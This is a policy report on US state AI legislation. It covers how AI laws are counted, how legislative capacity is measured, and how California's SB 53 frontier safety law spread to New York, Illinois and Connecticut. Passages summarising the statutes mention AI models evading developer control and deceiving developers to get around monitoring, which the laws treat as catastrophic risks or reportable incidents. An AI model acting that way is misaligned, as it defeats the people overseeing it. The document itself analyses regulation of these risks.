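# Whether AI laws are made where the risks are or where legislatures have the capacity to make them

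## AI laws, legislative capacity and exposure to risk

In the United States, state legislatures write most of the law on artificial intelligence (AI). In *From Proposal to Passage* (2026), the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that tracks AI legislation, counted 27 state laws and one federal law from 2023 to 2025 that affect private companies building or using AI. Most state laws deal with particular uses, such as faked images of real people or chatbots that act as companions. A handful deal with catastrophic risk, the possibility that a frontier model (one of the most capable AI systems of its time) contributes to mass casualties or very large damage.

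A state can pass many AI laws without passing any on catastrophic risk. MultiState, a firm that tracks bills for clients, counted the states' major actions on AI (laws, regulations and executive orders) up to the end of 2025 in its *2025 State of State AI Policy*. Texas had 16, Illinois and New York had 15 each, and Utah had 14. Yet by October 2026 New York and Illinois had frontier laws, which place duties on the developers of frontier models because of catastrophic risk, and Texas and Utah did not. California, with 38 major actions, was the only other state with such a law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

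The difference might come from legislative capacity, which is the time, staff, money and expertise a legislature has for studying a problem and drafting a law. Some legislatures have far more of it than others. The difference might instead come from exposure, meaning a state's connection to the risk, or from which party governs and which interests organise. To test these explanations, researchers first have to decide what counts as an AI law, which is difficult.

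### Counting AI laws

Published counts for 2025 range from 20 to 159 enacted AI laws and from 210 to 1,208 AI bills, mostly because the sources define AI legislation differently. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* includes almost anything related to AI, such as self-driving cars, facial recognition, study committees and budget items for teaching people to use AI. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) includes only bills that could directly or indirectly affect private developers and users of AI. It excludes criminal statutes, elections, housing, public education and bills that mention AI in passing. *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025), from New York University's Center on Technology Policy, counts enacted laws and puts data centres in a separate category. The Transparency Coalition (2025) published its list in late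 October, before the year's last bills were signed.

| Who counted | Bills introduced in 2025 | Laws enacted in 2025 | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 1,208 | 145 | Anything related to AI |
| Brennen and colleagues | no figure | 159 | AI laws, without data centres |
| Transparency Coalition | nearly 600 | 73 | AI laws signed by late October |
| Gluck and colleagues | 210 | 20 | Bills affecting private companies, some still unsigned |

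One list of bills can also yield several totals. The National Conference of State Legislatures tracked 1,033 AI bills in 2025. Gluck and colleagues sorted them and found that 295, about 30 per cent, placed obligations on industry. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, put the conference's count of "private sector" bills at 589. The higher figure presumably includes many bills that concern private companies without requiring anything of them. Totals vary within a single state too. CAID (2026), a tracker of state AI legislation, lists 108 AI-related bills for Colorado since 2021, of which 38 have AI as their main subject, and 13 of those became law.

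The number of AI laws and bills also depends on the date of the count. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) listed 136 laws out of 1,136 bills on 21 November 2025, and the firm had added nine laws and 72 bills by the end of the year. Some bills carry over from one year to the next, so adding up yearly totals of introduced bills counts them twice. Of the 300 bills in JD Supra's *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026), a tally from 1 February 2026, about 130 had carried over from 2025.

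The number of bills rose again in 2026. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) counts more than 1,500 in 45 states. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) gives the latest national total of enacted laws, with 109 on AI and 28 on data centres as of 1 July. By the same date in 2025, states had enacted 121 AI laws, and they added 38 more by the end of that year. If they add as many in the second half of 2026, the year's total will be about 147. States have certainly enacted some since July. California had enacted no AI law in 2026 by 1 July, but *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), a December release from a technology trade association, lists several from the state on chatbots and digital replicas.

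The number of states enacting AI laws fell more sharply than the number of laws. Only 29 states had enacted one by July 2026, compared with 39 a year earlier. Part of the drop is because Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular session in even-numbered years. Comparing Texas with California in 2026 alone would mean comparing a legislature that had no regular session with one that sat for most of the year.

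### Bills, statutes and enforcement

Introducing a bill does not commit a state to anything, and about 12 per cent of the AI bills on MultiState's list in 2025 became law. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI*, which draws on the think tank's own tracker, found that New York introduced the most AI legislation that year but Texas passed the most. A study that counts introduced bills therefore measures what legislators want to discuss, or want voters to see them discussing. Enacted laws are a closer measure of where AI laws are made.

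Even a list of "enacted" laws can include bills that a governor may still veto. Of the 20 laws that Gluck and colleagues listed in October 2025, nine had passed both chambers but still awaited a governor's decision. In the same year, Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094, a broad bill on AI in high-stakes decisions, and the governor vetoed it.

An enacted law may never be enforced. In 2024 Colorado passed the country's broadest AI law, which required developers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. According to Built In, the act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but lawmakers voted to delay it. In May 2026 they repealed and replaced it (LexBlog, 2026). The original act still counts in the 2024 totals, although no company ever had to comply with it. Courts can also delay a law. New York's 2025 rule requiring sellers to disclose personalised algorithmic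 pricing went before a federal appeals court after a retailers' association challenged it on free-speech grounds. None of the national totals above include investigations or penalties, so a country with a high count may do very little enforcement.

The laws also differ in what they require. MultiState sorted 144 of the 2025 laws by their main requirement. Sixty-seven restrict deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. Another 27 contain no mandate, and 22 bind only public bodies. The remaining 28 impose specific, mostly narrow duties on private developers or users of AI, and two of them are the frontier laws of California and New York.

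Two frontier laws out of 144 is 1.4 per cent. NYU's totals for 2025 and the first half of 2026, plus the later Illinois frontier law, give three frontier laws in about 270, or roughly one per cent. The share is a little higher among introduced bills, with frontier and foundation models accounting for 2.9 per cent in Gluck and colleagues' classification. Very few companies build frontier models and a single statute may reach all of them, so the small share does not prove neglect. But any statistic about "AI laws" in general overwhelmingly describes laws on other subjects.

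### Measuring a legislature's capacity

Researchers usually measure legislative capacity by professionalism, and professionalism by the Squire index, which the political scientist Peverill Squire created more than thirty years ago. The index compares each state legislature with the US Congress on legislators' pay, days in session and staff per member. It divides each state figure by the congressional one and takes the simple average of the three ratios. A score of 1 would mean parity with Congress, and a score of 0 would mean no resemblance.

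*A Squire Index Update* (Squire, 2023) gives the latest scores, which are for 2021. California scores highest, at 0.732, and New Hampshire lowest, at 0.062. The median is 0.235. New Hampshire has not changed its legislators' pay since 1889. Squire also computed a version without session days, which shows how much they contribute to each state's score.

| State | Score, 2021 | Rank | Score from pay and staff only | Rank |
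|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.732 | 1 | 0.681 | 1 |
| New York | 0.699 | 3 | 0.526 | 2 |
| Ohio | 0.641 | 6 | 0.244 | 10 |
| Illinois | 0.331 | 10 | 0.288 | 5 |
| Texas | 0.215 | 27 | 0.182 | 19 |
| Utah | 0.101 | 46 | 0.061 | 42 |
| New Hampshire | 0.062 | 50 | 0.006 | 50 |

The missing ratio, session length relative to Congress, can be calculated from the two versions. California's legislature sat for about 0.83 times as many days as Congress and New Hampshire's for about 0.17. Ohio's figure comes out above 1.4, but it is unreliable because states report session length differently. Some report the days on which they met, some report calendar days, and others report only the dates on which a session opened and closed. Squire multiplies calendar days by five-sevenths, but this still overstates how much a legislature met if it left its session formally open through the pandemic year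 of 2020. He regards session length as the weakest component but keeps it because he considers time spent on policy a real part of capacity.

For AI, the more serious gap is that the index doesn't measure expertise. It counts staff regardless of what they know, so an adviser who can read a technical evaluation of a model adds as much as one who answers constituents' letters. A small legislature with two well-informed members and a good outside adviser might draft a competent AI bill, but its score would not reflect that ability. The index also leaves out the agencies and attorneys general who would have to apply a law.

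The scores also have changed little over time. Those for 1979 and 2021 correlate at 0.83, where 1 would mean that the states had kept their relative positions exactly. Such stable scores cannot explain why state AI bills rose from fewer than 200 in 2023 to more than 1,200 in 2025. At best, they can explain which states acted. Population complicates even that explanation, since the five highest-scoring legislatures are all in states with large populations and the five lowest are in states with small ones. Other things that come with size, such as a bigger economy or more technology companies, will therefore tend to rise and fall with the score.

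### Tracing a policy from state to state

States also watch one another. Policy diffusion occurs when one government's choice of a policy changes the chance that another adopts it. In *Researchers in the Laboratories of Democracy*, a review of 25 years of work on the subject, Matthews and Boehmke (2026) insist that similar action is not enough to establish diffusion and that a researcher has to show influence. The laws on companion chatbots show why this is difficult. Fourteen states passed laws on these chatbots, or on something close to them, in the first half of 2026. Legislators in each state could have reacted separately to the same news stories, but Brennen found that most of the new laws build on the statutes that California and New York had enacted a year before, which looks like diffusion.

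Researchers usually describe four mechanisms for that influence: learning, competition, imitation and coercion. Legislators learn when they judge a policy by how it fared elsewhere, for example if they dropped a broad discrimination bill after watching Colorado's troubles. States compete when one exempts data centres from tax because it fears losing investment to a neighbour that has already done so. Imitation means copying another government without much regard to results. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan describe a Massachusetts bill that reproduces the text of California's frontier law, and this may be an example of imitation. Coercion is pressure from a government with some power over the state. President Trump's executive order of December 2025, for example, told the Commerce Department to explore withholding federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

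It is hard to tell from a law's text why its drafters copied another state. The Massachusetts drafters may have copied California's law because California had passed it, or because they had studied it closely and thought it good.

The standard method for testing such explanations is event history analysis, which Frances Berry and William Berry brought into the field in 1990 with a study of state lotteries. The researcher takes one policy and lists, for each year, the states that do not yet have it. A state that adopts the policy that year gets a 1 and leaves the list; every other state gets a 0 and stays on. A regression then estimates how a state's chance of adopting the policy in a given year changes with possible predictors, such as its Squire score, its governing party, or the number of neighbouring states that already have it. The last of these predictors is the usual test for diffusion.

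Frontier laws provide little data for this method. If the dataset starts in 2025, it includes all fifty states that year. California and New York adopt laws, which leaves 48 states for 2026, when Illinois adopts one. The dataset then has 98 rows and three adoptions, whereas Matthews and Boehmke describe a typical study of a single policy as having two or three dozen adoptions. No two of the three states share a border, so a count of neighbouring adopters would not detect any influence between them, even if the later laws were based entirely on California's. Texas would be recorded as not adopting a law in 2026, although its legislature held no regular session that year.

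When adoptions are rare, researchers often pool many policies into one analysis. This gives them more adoptions to work with, but it assumes that the policies spread in broadly the same way, unless the model lets the effects differ from one policy to another. That is a strong assumption for AI laws. Nearly half of the AI laws of 2025 concern deepfakes, so a pooled estimate could describe the politics of deepfakes accurately and still be wrong about frontier models.

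## The laws on catastrophic AI risk and how they spread from California

California, New York and Illinois enacted their frontier AI laws within ten months of one another. Long passages match word for word, and this shared text goes back to a failed California bill. Three adoptions are too few for a regression, but comparing the statutes shows what each legislature took from the others and what it wrote itself.

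### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut a model down. According to a California State Assembly analysis written while the bill was in committee, it would also have required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were, protected whistleblowers, and created a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Committee amendments added a Board of Frontier Models and outside audits starting in 2028.

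Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He also turned to a group of outside experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* says the report strongly emphasized transparency and reporting, and suggests that this may have encouraged Wiener to try again. In July, Wiener rewrote SB 53, which he had introduced in January, to include the report's findings.

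The new bill's official sponsors, the outside groups that promoted it, were Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, according to California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Legislators then narrowed the bill. According to a later California State Assembly analysis, amendments confined the main duties to developers with at least $500 million in revenue and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the country's first frontier safety law.

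The full text of SB 53 is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains one is a frontier developer, and a *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

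The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

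A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces these risks, secures unreleased models and handles dangers from using its models internally. It must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use.

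SB 53 sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. The state can fine a large developer for breaking the developer's own framework, but the developer decides what to commit to in it. This is the main change from SB 1047, which would have imposed an external standard of care. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily, so for them SB 53 made an existing practice enforceable.

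The duty to report accidents is narrow. Developers must report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its output) as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft leads to death or injury. They must report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring even if no one is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish a shorter transparency report, but the penalty clause covers only large developers. New York and Illinois later copied that clause, including this gap.

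### New York replaces its own bill

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53, so the act did not begin as a copy of that law. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the original test for a covered model was more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. SB 1047 had used the same thresholds. If New York's drafters were following California in the spring of 2025, they were following SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed.

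California already had a law, SB 53, when Governor Kathy Hochul had to decide on New York's RAISE Act. She signed the act on 19 December 2025, but only after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it to align with SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her signing memorandum, in which she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), legislators introduced the amendments on 6 January 2026 and the second chamber passed them on 11 March. Hochul signed them on 27 March, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

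Although it is called an amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals and replaces the whole article that Hochul signed in December. Its definitions of catastrophic risk, critical safety incident and frontier model match California's almost word for word, as do the ten topics that a framework must address. Some of its legislative findings also come from California. It repeats the California legislature's warning that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks from both malicious uses and malfunctions, but omits the examples of hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

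The replacement also omits whistleblower protections, which SB 53 includes, and outside audits. MultiState found both in earlier versions of New York's bill. The replacement has lower fines than the original proposal and no equivalent of CalCompute, which SB 53 kept only as a plan that depends on later funding.

New York's additions dealt more with administration than with safety. The state created an office inside the Department of Financial Services, its financial regulator, to receive reports and write rules. A large developer must file a disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and it must pay a share of the office's costs. The office may also consider requiring further reports or publications, while California gave its Office of Emergency Services no comparable general power to add duties. Developers must report incidents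 within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat violations can cost $3 million rather than $1 million.

New York's legislature passed its frontier AI bill in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53 in September, so California's law cannot have caused that vote. SB 53 certainly changed the content of New York's law, and it may have made Governor Hochul more willing to sign, since it gave her a finished text that another governor had already accepted.

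### Illinois combines the two and adds audits

Illinois legislators tried several versions of California's text. In February 2026 Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), which was modelled on California's act and included a public computing cluster like California's, called ILCompute. A House bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4799* (2026), included the same cluster and also took the title of California's act.

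Illinois Representative Daniel Didech's HB 4705, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, went further. It combined duties on frontier developers with outside audits and child-safety rules for chatbots. It would have forbidden large developers to use or deploy a frontier model that posed "unreasonable catastrophic risk", which is closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It would also have made any theft of a frontier model's weights reportable, even if no one was hurt.

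Despite its extra duties, the Illinois bill is clearly based on SB 53. SB 53 opens with sixteen findings, and the Illinois bill repeats thirteen of them in the same order, with small changes of wording. One of these changes replaces wildfires with "agriculture" as an area where legislators hoped AI would help. The three findings it omits are the claim that California leads the world in AI and the two references to the California governor's expert group.

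In April, OpenAI and Anthropic were backing opposing bills on responsibility for AI catastrophes (Munis, 2026). OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would have let a developer meet the bill's safety-protocol requirement by agreeing to follow requirements adopted under the EU's AI Act or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency (Illinois General Assembly). Anthropic supported Didech's stricter plan.

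SB 315 was the compromise. *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) describes two long hearings on nearly four dozen AI bills and private talks that included both companies. Edly-Allen had sponsored a Senate version of Didech's bill but dropped it for SB 315 because of what she called "recommendations and red lines" in those talks. Both companies then supported SB 315.

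LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that Edly-Allen filed an amendment on 11 May that put the new text into an existing 2025 bill titled "BUSINESS-TECH". The Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 on 27 May, 16 days after she filed the amendment. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

The definitions, frameworks and whistleblower rules in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* come from California. The 72-hour deadline, the higher fine for repeat violations, the disclosure statements and the fees come from New York, as does a drafting mistake. New York's penalty for failing to file a disclosure statement applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term that New York's act never defines, although it defines a frontier model and a large frontier developer. The Illinois act has the same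 penalty with the same undefined term. It also has an error of its own, because it exempts employee reports "made under Section 30" from public-records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20.

The main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, which a company must hire from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

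The auditor checks compliance with the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, and assesses the company's internal controls. A developer could therefore pass by faithfully following a weak framework. Even so, an audit gives the state information from someone other than the developer. "We need to have outside reporting rather than reporting from within," Edly-Allen said. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit.

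The audit was also the most disputed part of the bill. The Senate Republican leader, John Curran, saw nothing in the first draft to stop his next-door neighbour from serving as an auditor (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*). Later amendments set qualifications, and Curran became a co-sponsor. TechNet, a technology trade group, still objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgments without national standards. In response to doubts that competent auditors exist, Didech said legislators had looked into it and found a growing number of small specialist firms, as well as large accounting firms, able to do the work (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*).

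*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) correctly calls Illinois the first state to mandate such audits, though SB 1047 and New York's drafts had included the idea. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists two more features as distinctive, the internal reporting channel for whistleblowers and the ban on local AI rules, but SB 53 already had both. Its internal channel has the same monthly updates to the employee and quarterly reports to directors. Illinois's ban is somewhat wider because it reserves all regulation of frontier models to the state, while California's covers only local rules about catastrophic risk.

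### Connecticut's whistleblower section

Connecticut's SB 5, which Governor Ned Lamont signed in May 2026, mostly covers other subjects, such as companion chatbots and automated hiring. Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill Into Law* (2026) lists "frontier model governance" among the law's contents, but Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* and the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) mention only whistleblower protections for frontier AI.

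Section 2 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) regulates frontier developers only as employers. It applies to anyone doing business in the state who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers may not have rules or contracts that allow retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger, and they must tell the relevant staff about their rights. By 1 January 2027, large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel for reports. The section does not require developers to have a safety framework, publish risk assessments or report incidents to the state.

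The wording of Connecticut's section also comes from California. SB 53 has two sets of definitions, one for its transparency rules and a slightly broader one for its changes to the labour code. In the labour-code version, a theft of weights counts if it damages property, even if nobody is hurt, and the rules refer to foundation models in general. Connecticut's section has both features, so its drafters evidently worked from that version and left out the rest of SB 53. They also cut "evading control" from the definition of catastrophic risk, although the section still covers employees who handle the risk of losing control of a model.

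A broad count of frontier laws would include Connecticut's law, because section 2 places duties on frontier developers related to catastrophic risk. The American Enterprise Institute leaves it out of its comparison, which seems reasonable because the section doesn't require developers to assess or disclose risks.

### The four statutes compared

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | Connecticut SB 5, section 2 |
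|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | 1 October 2026 |
| Training compute | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | Same |
| Revenue of a "large" developer | More than $500 million a year | Same | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from weapons help, unsupervised crime or cyberattack, or evading control | Same | Same | Same, without evading control |
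| Safety framework | Large developers publish it, follow it and review it yearly | Same | Same, from 2028 | None |
| Reporting an incident to the state | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | None |
| Incident with imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 | None |
| Main civil penalty, at most | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1,000 per violation |
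| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | No state body |

The fines are small for the companies concerned. A developer counts as large only if its revenue is at least $500 million, so a first fine of $1 million would be at most 0.2 per cent of its revenue.

The laws also differ in how a future federal rule could replace them. In California and New York, a developer may meet the state's incident-reporting duty by complying with an equivalent federal standard that the state has designated. Illinois lets developers meet the whole act this way, but only if the federal standard also requires comparable outside audits. A federal rule that covers only incident reporting could therefore replace the reporting duty in California and New York but not in Illinois.

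### Bills that did not become law

Most frontier bills have failed or stalled, even in the states that eventually passed one. California's SB 1047 was vetoed. Illinois's HB 4799 went to the House Rules Committee on 6 February 2026 and made no recorded progress after that. SB 315 replaced SB 3312 and HB 4705, and the sponsors of both earlier bills became sponsors of SB 315.

The common text has not yet become law elsewhere. The Massachusetts bill that reproduces SB 53 and a Michigan frontier bill, HB 4668, were before their legislatures in the 2025–26 session. Neither state was among the three with frontier laws when the American Enterprise Institute published its comparison on 22 October 2026. Both legislatures finish their two-year terms around the turn of the year, and bills that have not passed by then lapse and would have to be reintroduced in 2027.

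These cases limit what the three successes can show. Every legislature has been able to copy a ready-made text for free since September 2025, but Massachusetts still has no law, so having a text to copy is not enough.

### Why the later states copied

Legislators in New York and Illinois acted before anyone could know whether the frameworks required by California's SB 53 had made any model safer. Hochul agreed to adopt California's wording before the law had taken effect. When Illinois voted, the law was less than five months old, and California's emergency office does not have to publish its first summary of incidents until 1 January 2027. Legislators could still learn which duties a governor would sign into law and which ones the largest companies would accept. Jonathan Iwry, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania whom Schweikert quoted, described SB 315 as building on approaches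 that lawmakers "believed were politically achievable".

Competition for investment does not explain Illinois's law well. A state that feared losing developers would have reason to offer lighter rules than California's, but Illinois added an audit requirement. Competition explains New York's law a little better, because cutting the RAISE Act down to California's level removed a reason for companies to prefer one state over the other. But Hochul's stated objection was to vague drafting. Coercion cannot explain why states passed AI laws, because the federal government was pressing them not to.

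The remaining explanation is imitation, and the repeated findings and the undefined "large frontier model" are strong evidence of it. The copying was deliberate, because legislators wanted the laws to match. Schweikert reported that Illinois legislators were seeking a "de facto" national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists. OpenAI's Ann O'Leary said in a statement to Moore that the three states were helping to create "a de facto nationwide approach". Jeremy Kudon, whose American Innovators Network represents start-ups, complained that the audit broke a principle "that we would have three states all following the same framework". A company that must comply in several states saves money if the rules match, and a legislature that wants national rules gets closer to them by repeating what other states have enacted.

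Some organisations were active in more than one state. The Secure AI Project co-sponsored SB 53 in California, then testified in Illinois and asked for amendments there. This helps explain how a text could spread between states with no common border. It also means that the three adoptions are not independent. Once California had settled on thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million, later states had a reason to keep those numbers even if they were not the best ones, so any flaws in them would spread too.

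Under the bargain, Illinois replaced Didech's ban on unreasonable risk and his broader rule on stolen weights with the common text, but kept the audit. Iwry worried that such modest standards might "get locked in as the long-term norm".

The reasons politicians gave for acting also changed as the text moved. California's legislature began with the state's own industry, declaring that California was "leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research". Illinois's sponsors talked about danger to the public and about leading other states. Edly-Allen compared AI to the "Wild Wild West" and pointed out that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months. She said in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* that the state had a chance to "lead the nation". House Speaker Emanuel Chris Welch's *Welch, House Democrats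 Deliver Nation-Leading AI Accountability Law* likewise put Illinois "at the forefront of smart AI regulation".

Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, quotes Pritzker as saying that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but were unwilling. His argument would apply equally in any state, including those that have no frontier developer and have passed no such law.

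## The view that AI laws follow legislative capacity

A law on frontier models is harder to write than a law against deepfakes. Its drafters have to decide which models to cover, what counts as a catastrophe and what a company must disclose, and few people outside the industry know the subject well. People who explain AI laws by legislative capacity therefore expect legislatures with large staffs, long sessions and access to experts to act first, and other legislatures to copy them or wait.

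The three states with frontier laws fit this expectation. California, New York and Illinois rank first, third and tenth on the Squire index, which scores legislatures on pay, staff and session length. The chance that three states picked at random would all be in the top ten is about 0.6 per cent. That calculation treats the three decisions as independent, though, and New York and Illinois both borrowed from California. The other seven legislatures in the top ten, including Ohio's, have passed no such law.

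### From noticing a problem to passing a law

Someone in the legislature first has to notice a problem. Shipan and Volden (2006), in *Bottom-Up Federalism*, argue that this happens more often where legislators treat the job as full-time and have staff looking for policy ideas. Members of such legislatures also tend to hope for higher office, which gives them a reason to take up issues that matter beyond their own districts. A legislator in New Hampshire, with almost no pay and very little staff, has to follow AI research alone while working another job.

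Legislators then have to turn the concern into a bill. Jansa, Hansen and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, expected staff to matter most at this stage, because research offices and aides can work out how a proposal would fit the state's existing law. Legislators without that help are more likely to start from another state's bill or an interest group's draft. The borrowed text can contain mistakes. Missouri's governor vetoed a bill that cited the wrong federal statute, an error legislators had copied from a model bill by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that supplies draft laws to the states.

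Some legislatures have very little time for hearings. Wyoming's legislature met for 40 days in 2009 and 2010 combined, while New York's met for 458. Illinois held long hearings on dozens of AI bills, which a legislature could hardly do if it met for 20 days a year and also had to pass a budget in that time.

Answering industry objections may be the hardest part of making AI laws for a part-time legislature. Illinois legislators had looked into whether competent AI auditors existed, so they could answer critics who doubted it. Legislators with nobody to check such a claim must either take the lobbyist's word or guess.

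A long legislative calendar also helps lawmakers revive a defeated bill. In California, Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 less than four months after the veto of SB 1047. In Texas, a bill that the governor vetoed in the summer of 2025 could not return in a regular session until 2027.

### Learning from laws elsewhere

Research on smoking laws gives the capacity view some of its best support, though the evidence is indirect. Shipan and Volden studied whether city rules made state laws more likely between 1975 and 2000. They looked at three kinds of law: limits on smoking in government buildings, limits on smoking in restaurants, and bans on selling cigarettes outside their original packs. City rules could have a "snowball effect" by showing state legislators that a policy was popular and workable. They could also act as a "pressure valve", because the people who most wanted the policy would already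 have it at home and would stop asking for more.

The researchers used event history analysis on 2,256 observations, each covering one policy in one state in one year. Their main predictor was the share of a state's population living under a local restriction, counting cities with more than 50,000 people.

Averaged over all the states, local rules had no clear effect on state laws. The picture changed when Shipan and Volden let the effect vary with the legislature's Squire score. In their model, going from no local coverage to complete coverage changes the log-odds of a state law (its chances, on a logarithmic scale) by

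−4.54 + 14.03 × Squire score.

The sum is zero at a score of about 0.32. Local rules clearly made a state law less likely in states scoring below 0.20, which were just over half of the states, and clearly made one more likely in states scoring above 0.52. Between those scores, the direction of the effect was uncertain.

The effects could be large. Shipan and Volden also ran the analysis with legislators' salaries in place of the Squire score, and calculated a state's chance of passing a restaurant law in any one year:

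| Legislators' annual salary, in 2000 dollars | Chance with no local restaurant rules | Chance with half the population under local rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | Near zero |
| $35,000 | About 2.5% | About 2.5% |
| $70,000 | Under 2% | Over 16% |

These results support a narrower claim than the one about AI. Professionalism on its own had no significant effect on whether a state passed a smoking law, but it changed how legislators responded to what cities had done. Strong health lobbies had a similar influence, at least on the laws about cigarette packs, so a well-organised interest group may be able to do some of the work of a legislature's staff.

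The lesson is also hard to apply to frontier models. State legislators have almost no city regulation of these models to learn from, and both California and Illinois now restrict local rules on them. Professional legislatures might instead learn from other states, but New York and Illinois copied California's law before they could learn from its results.

### Which legislatures copy

Jansa and colleagues looked at the wording of laws. They collected nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread among the states between 1982 and 2014, and compared them by cosine similarity, a technique for detecting plagiarism. The method turns each bill into a list of word counts, A or B, and calculates

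similarity = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖).

After the researchers removed common words such as "the", two bills scored 1 if they used the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they shared no words. The researchers multiplied the scores by 100 and gave each law its highest score against any earlier state's law on the same subject.

On average, less professional legislatures copied more. The model predicted that a law from California would score 20.7 points lower on similarity than one from New Hampshire, or about 14 points with a different index of professionalism. For comparison, Indiana's law on leaving newborns safely with the authorities scored 71.2 against the Texas law it drew on, even though Indiana changed the age limit and added protection for the parent's identity. A model bill from an interest group raised similarity by about nine points.

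Staff seemed to matter more than pay or session length. In a model that included all three, only spending on staff had a significant effect. That effect was not significant in a second model with weaker statistical assumptions, and Jansa and colleagues call the finding suggestive.

New York fits this theory poorly. Its legislature is among the most professional in the country, yet it replaced its own frontier bill with California's text and introduced the undefined term "large frontier model" in doing so. A large staff evidently does not prevent drafting mistakes, or copying when legislators want their laws to match another state's.

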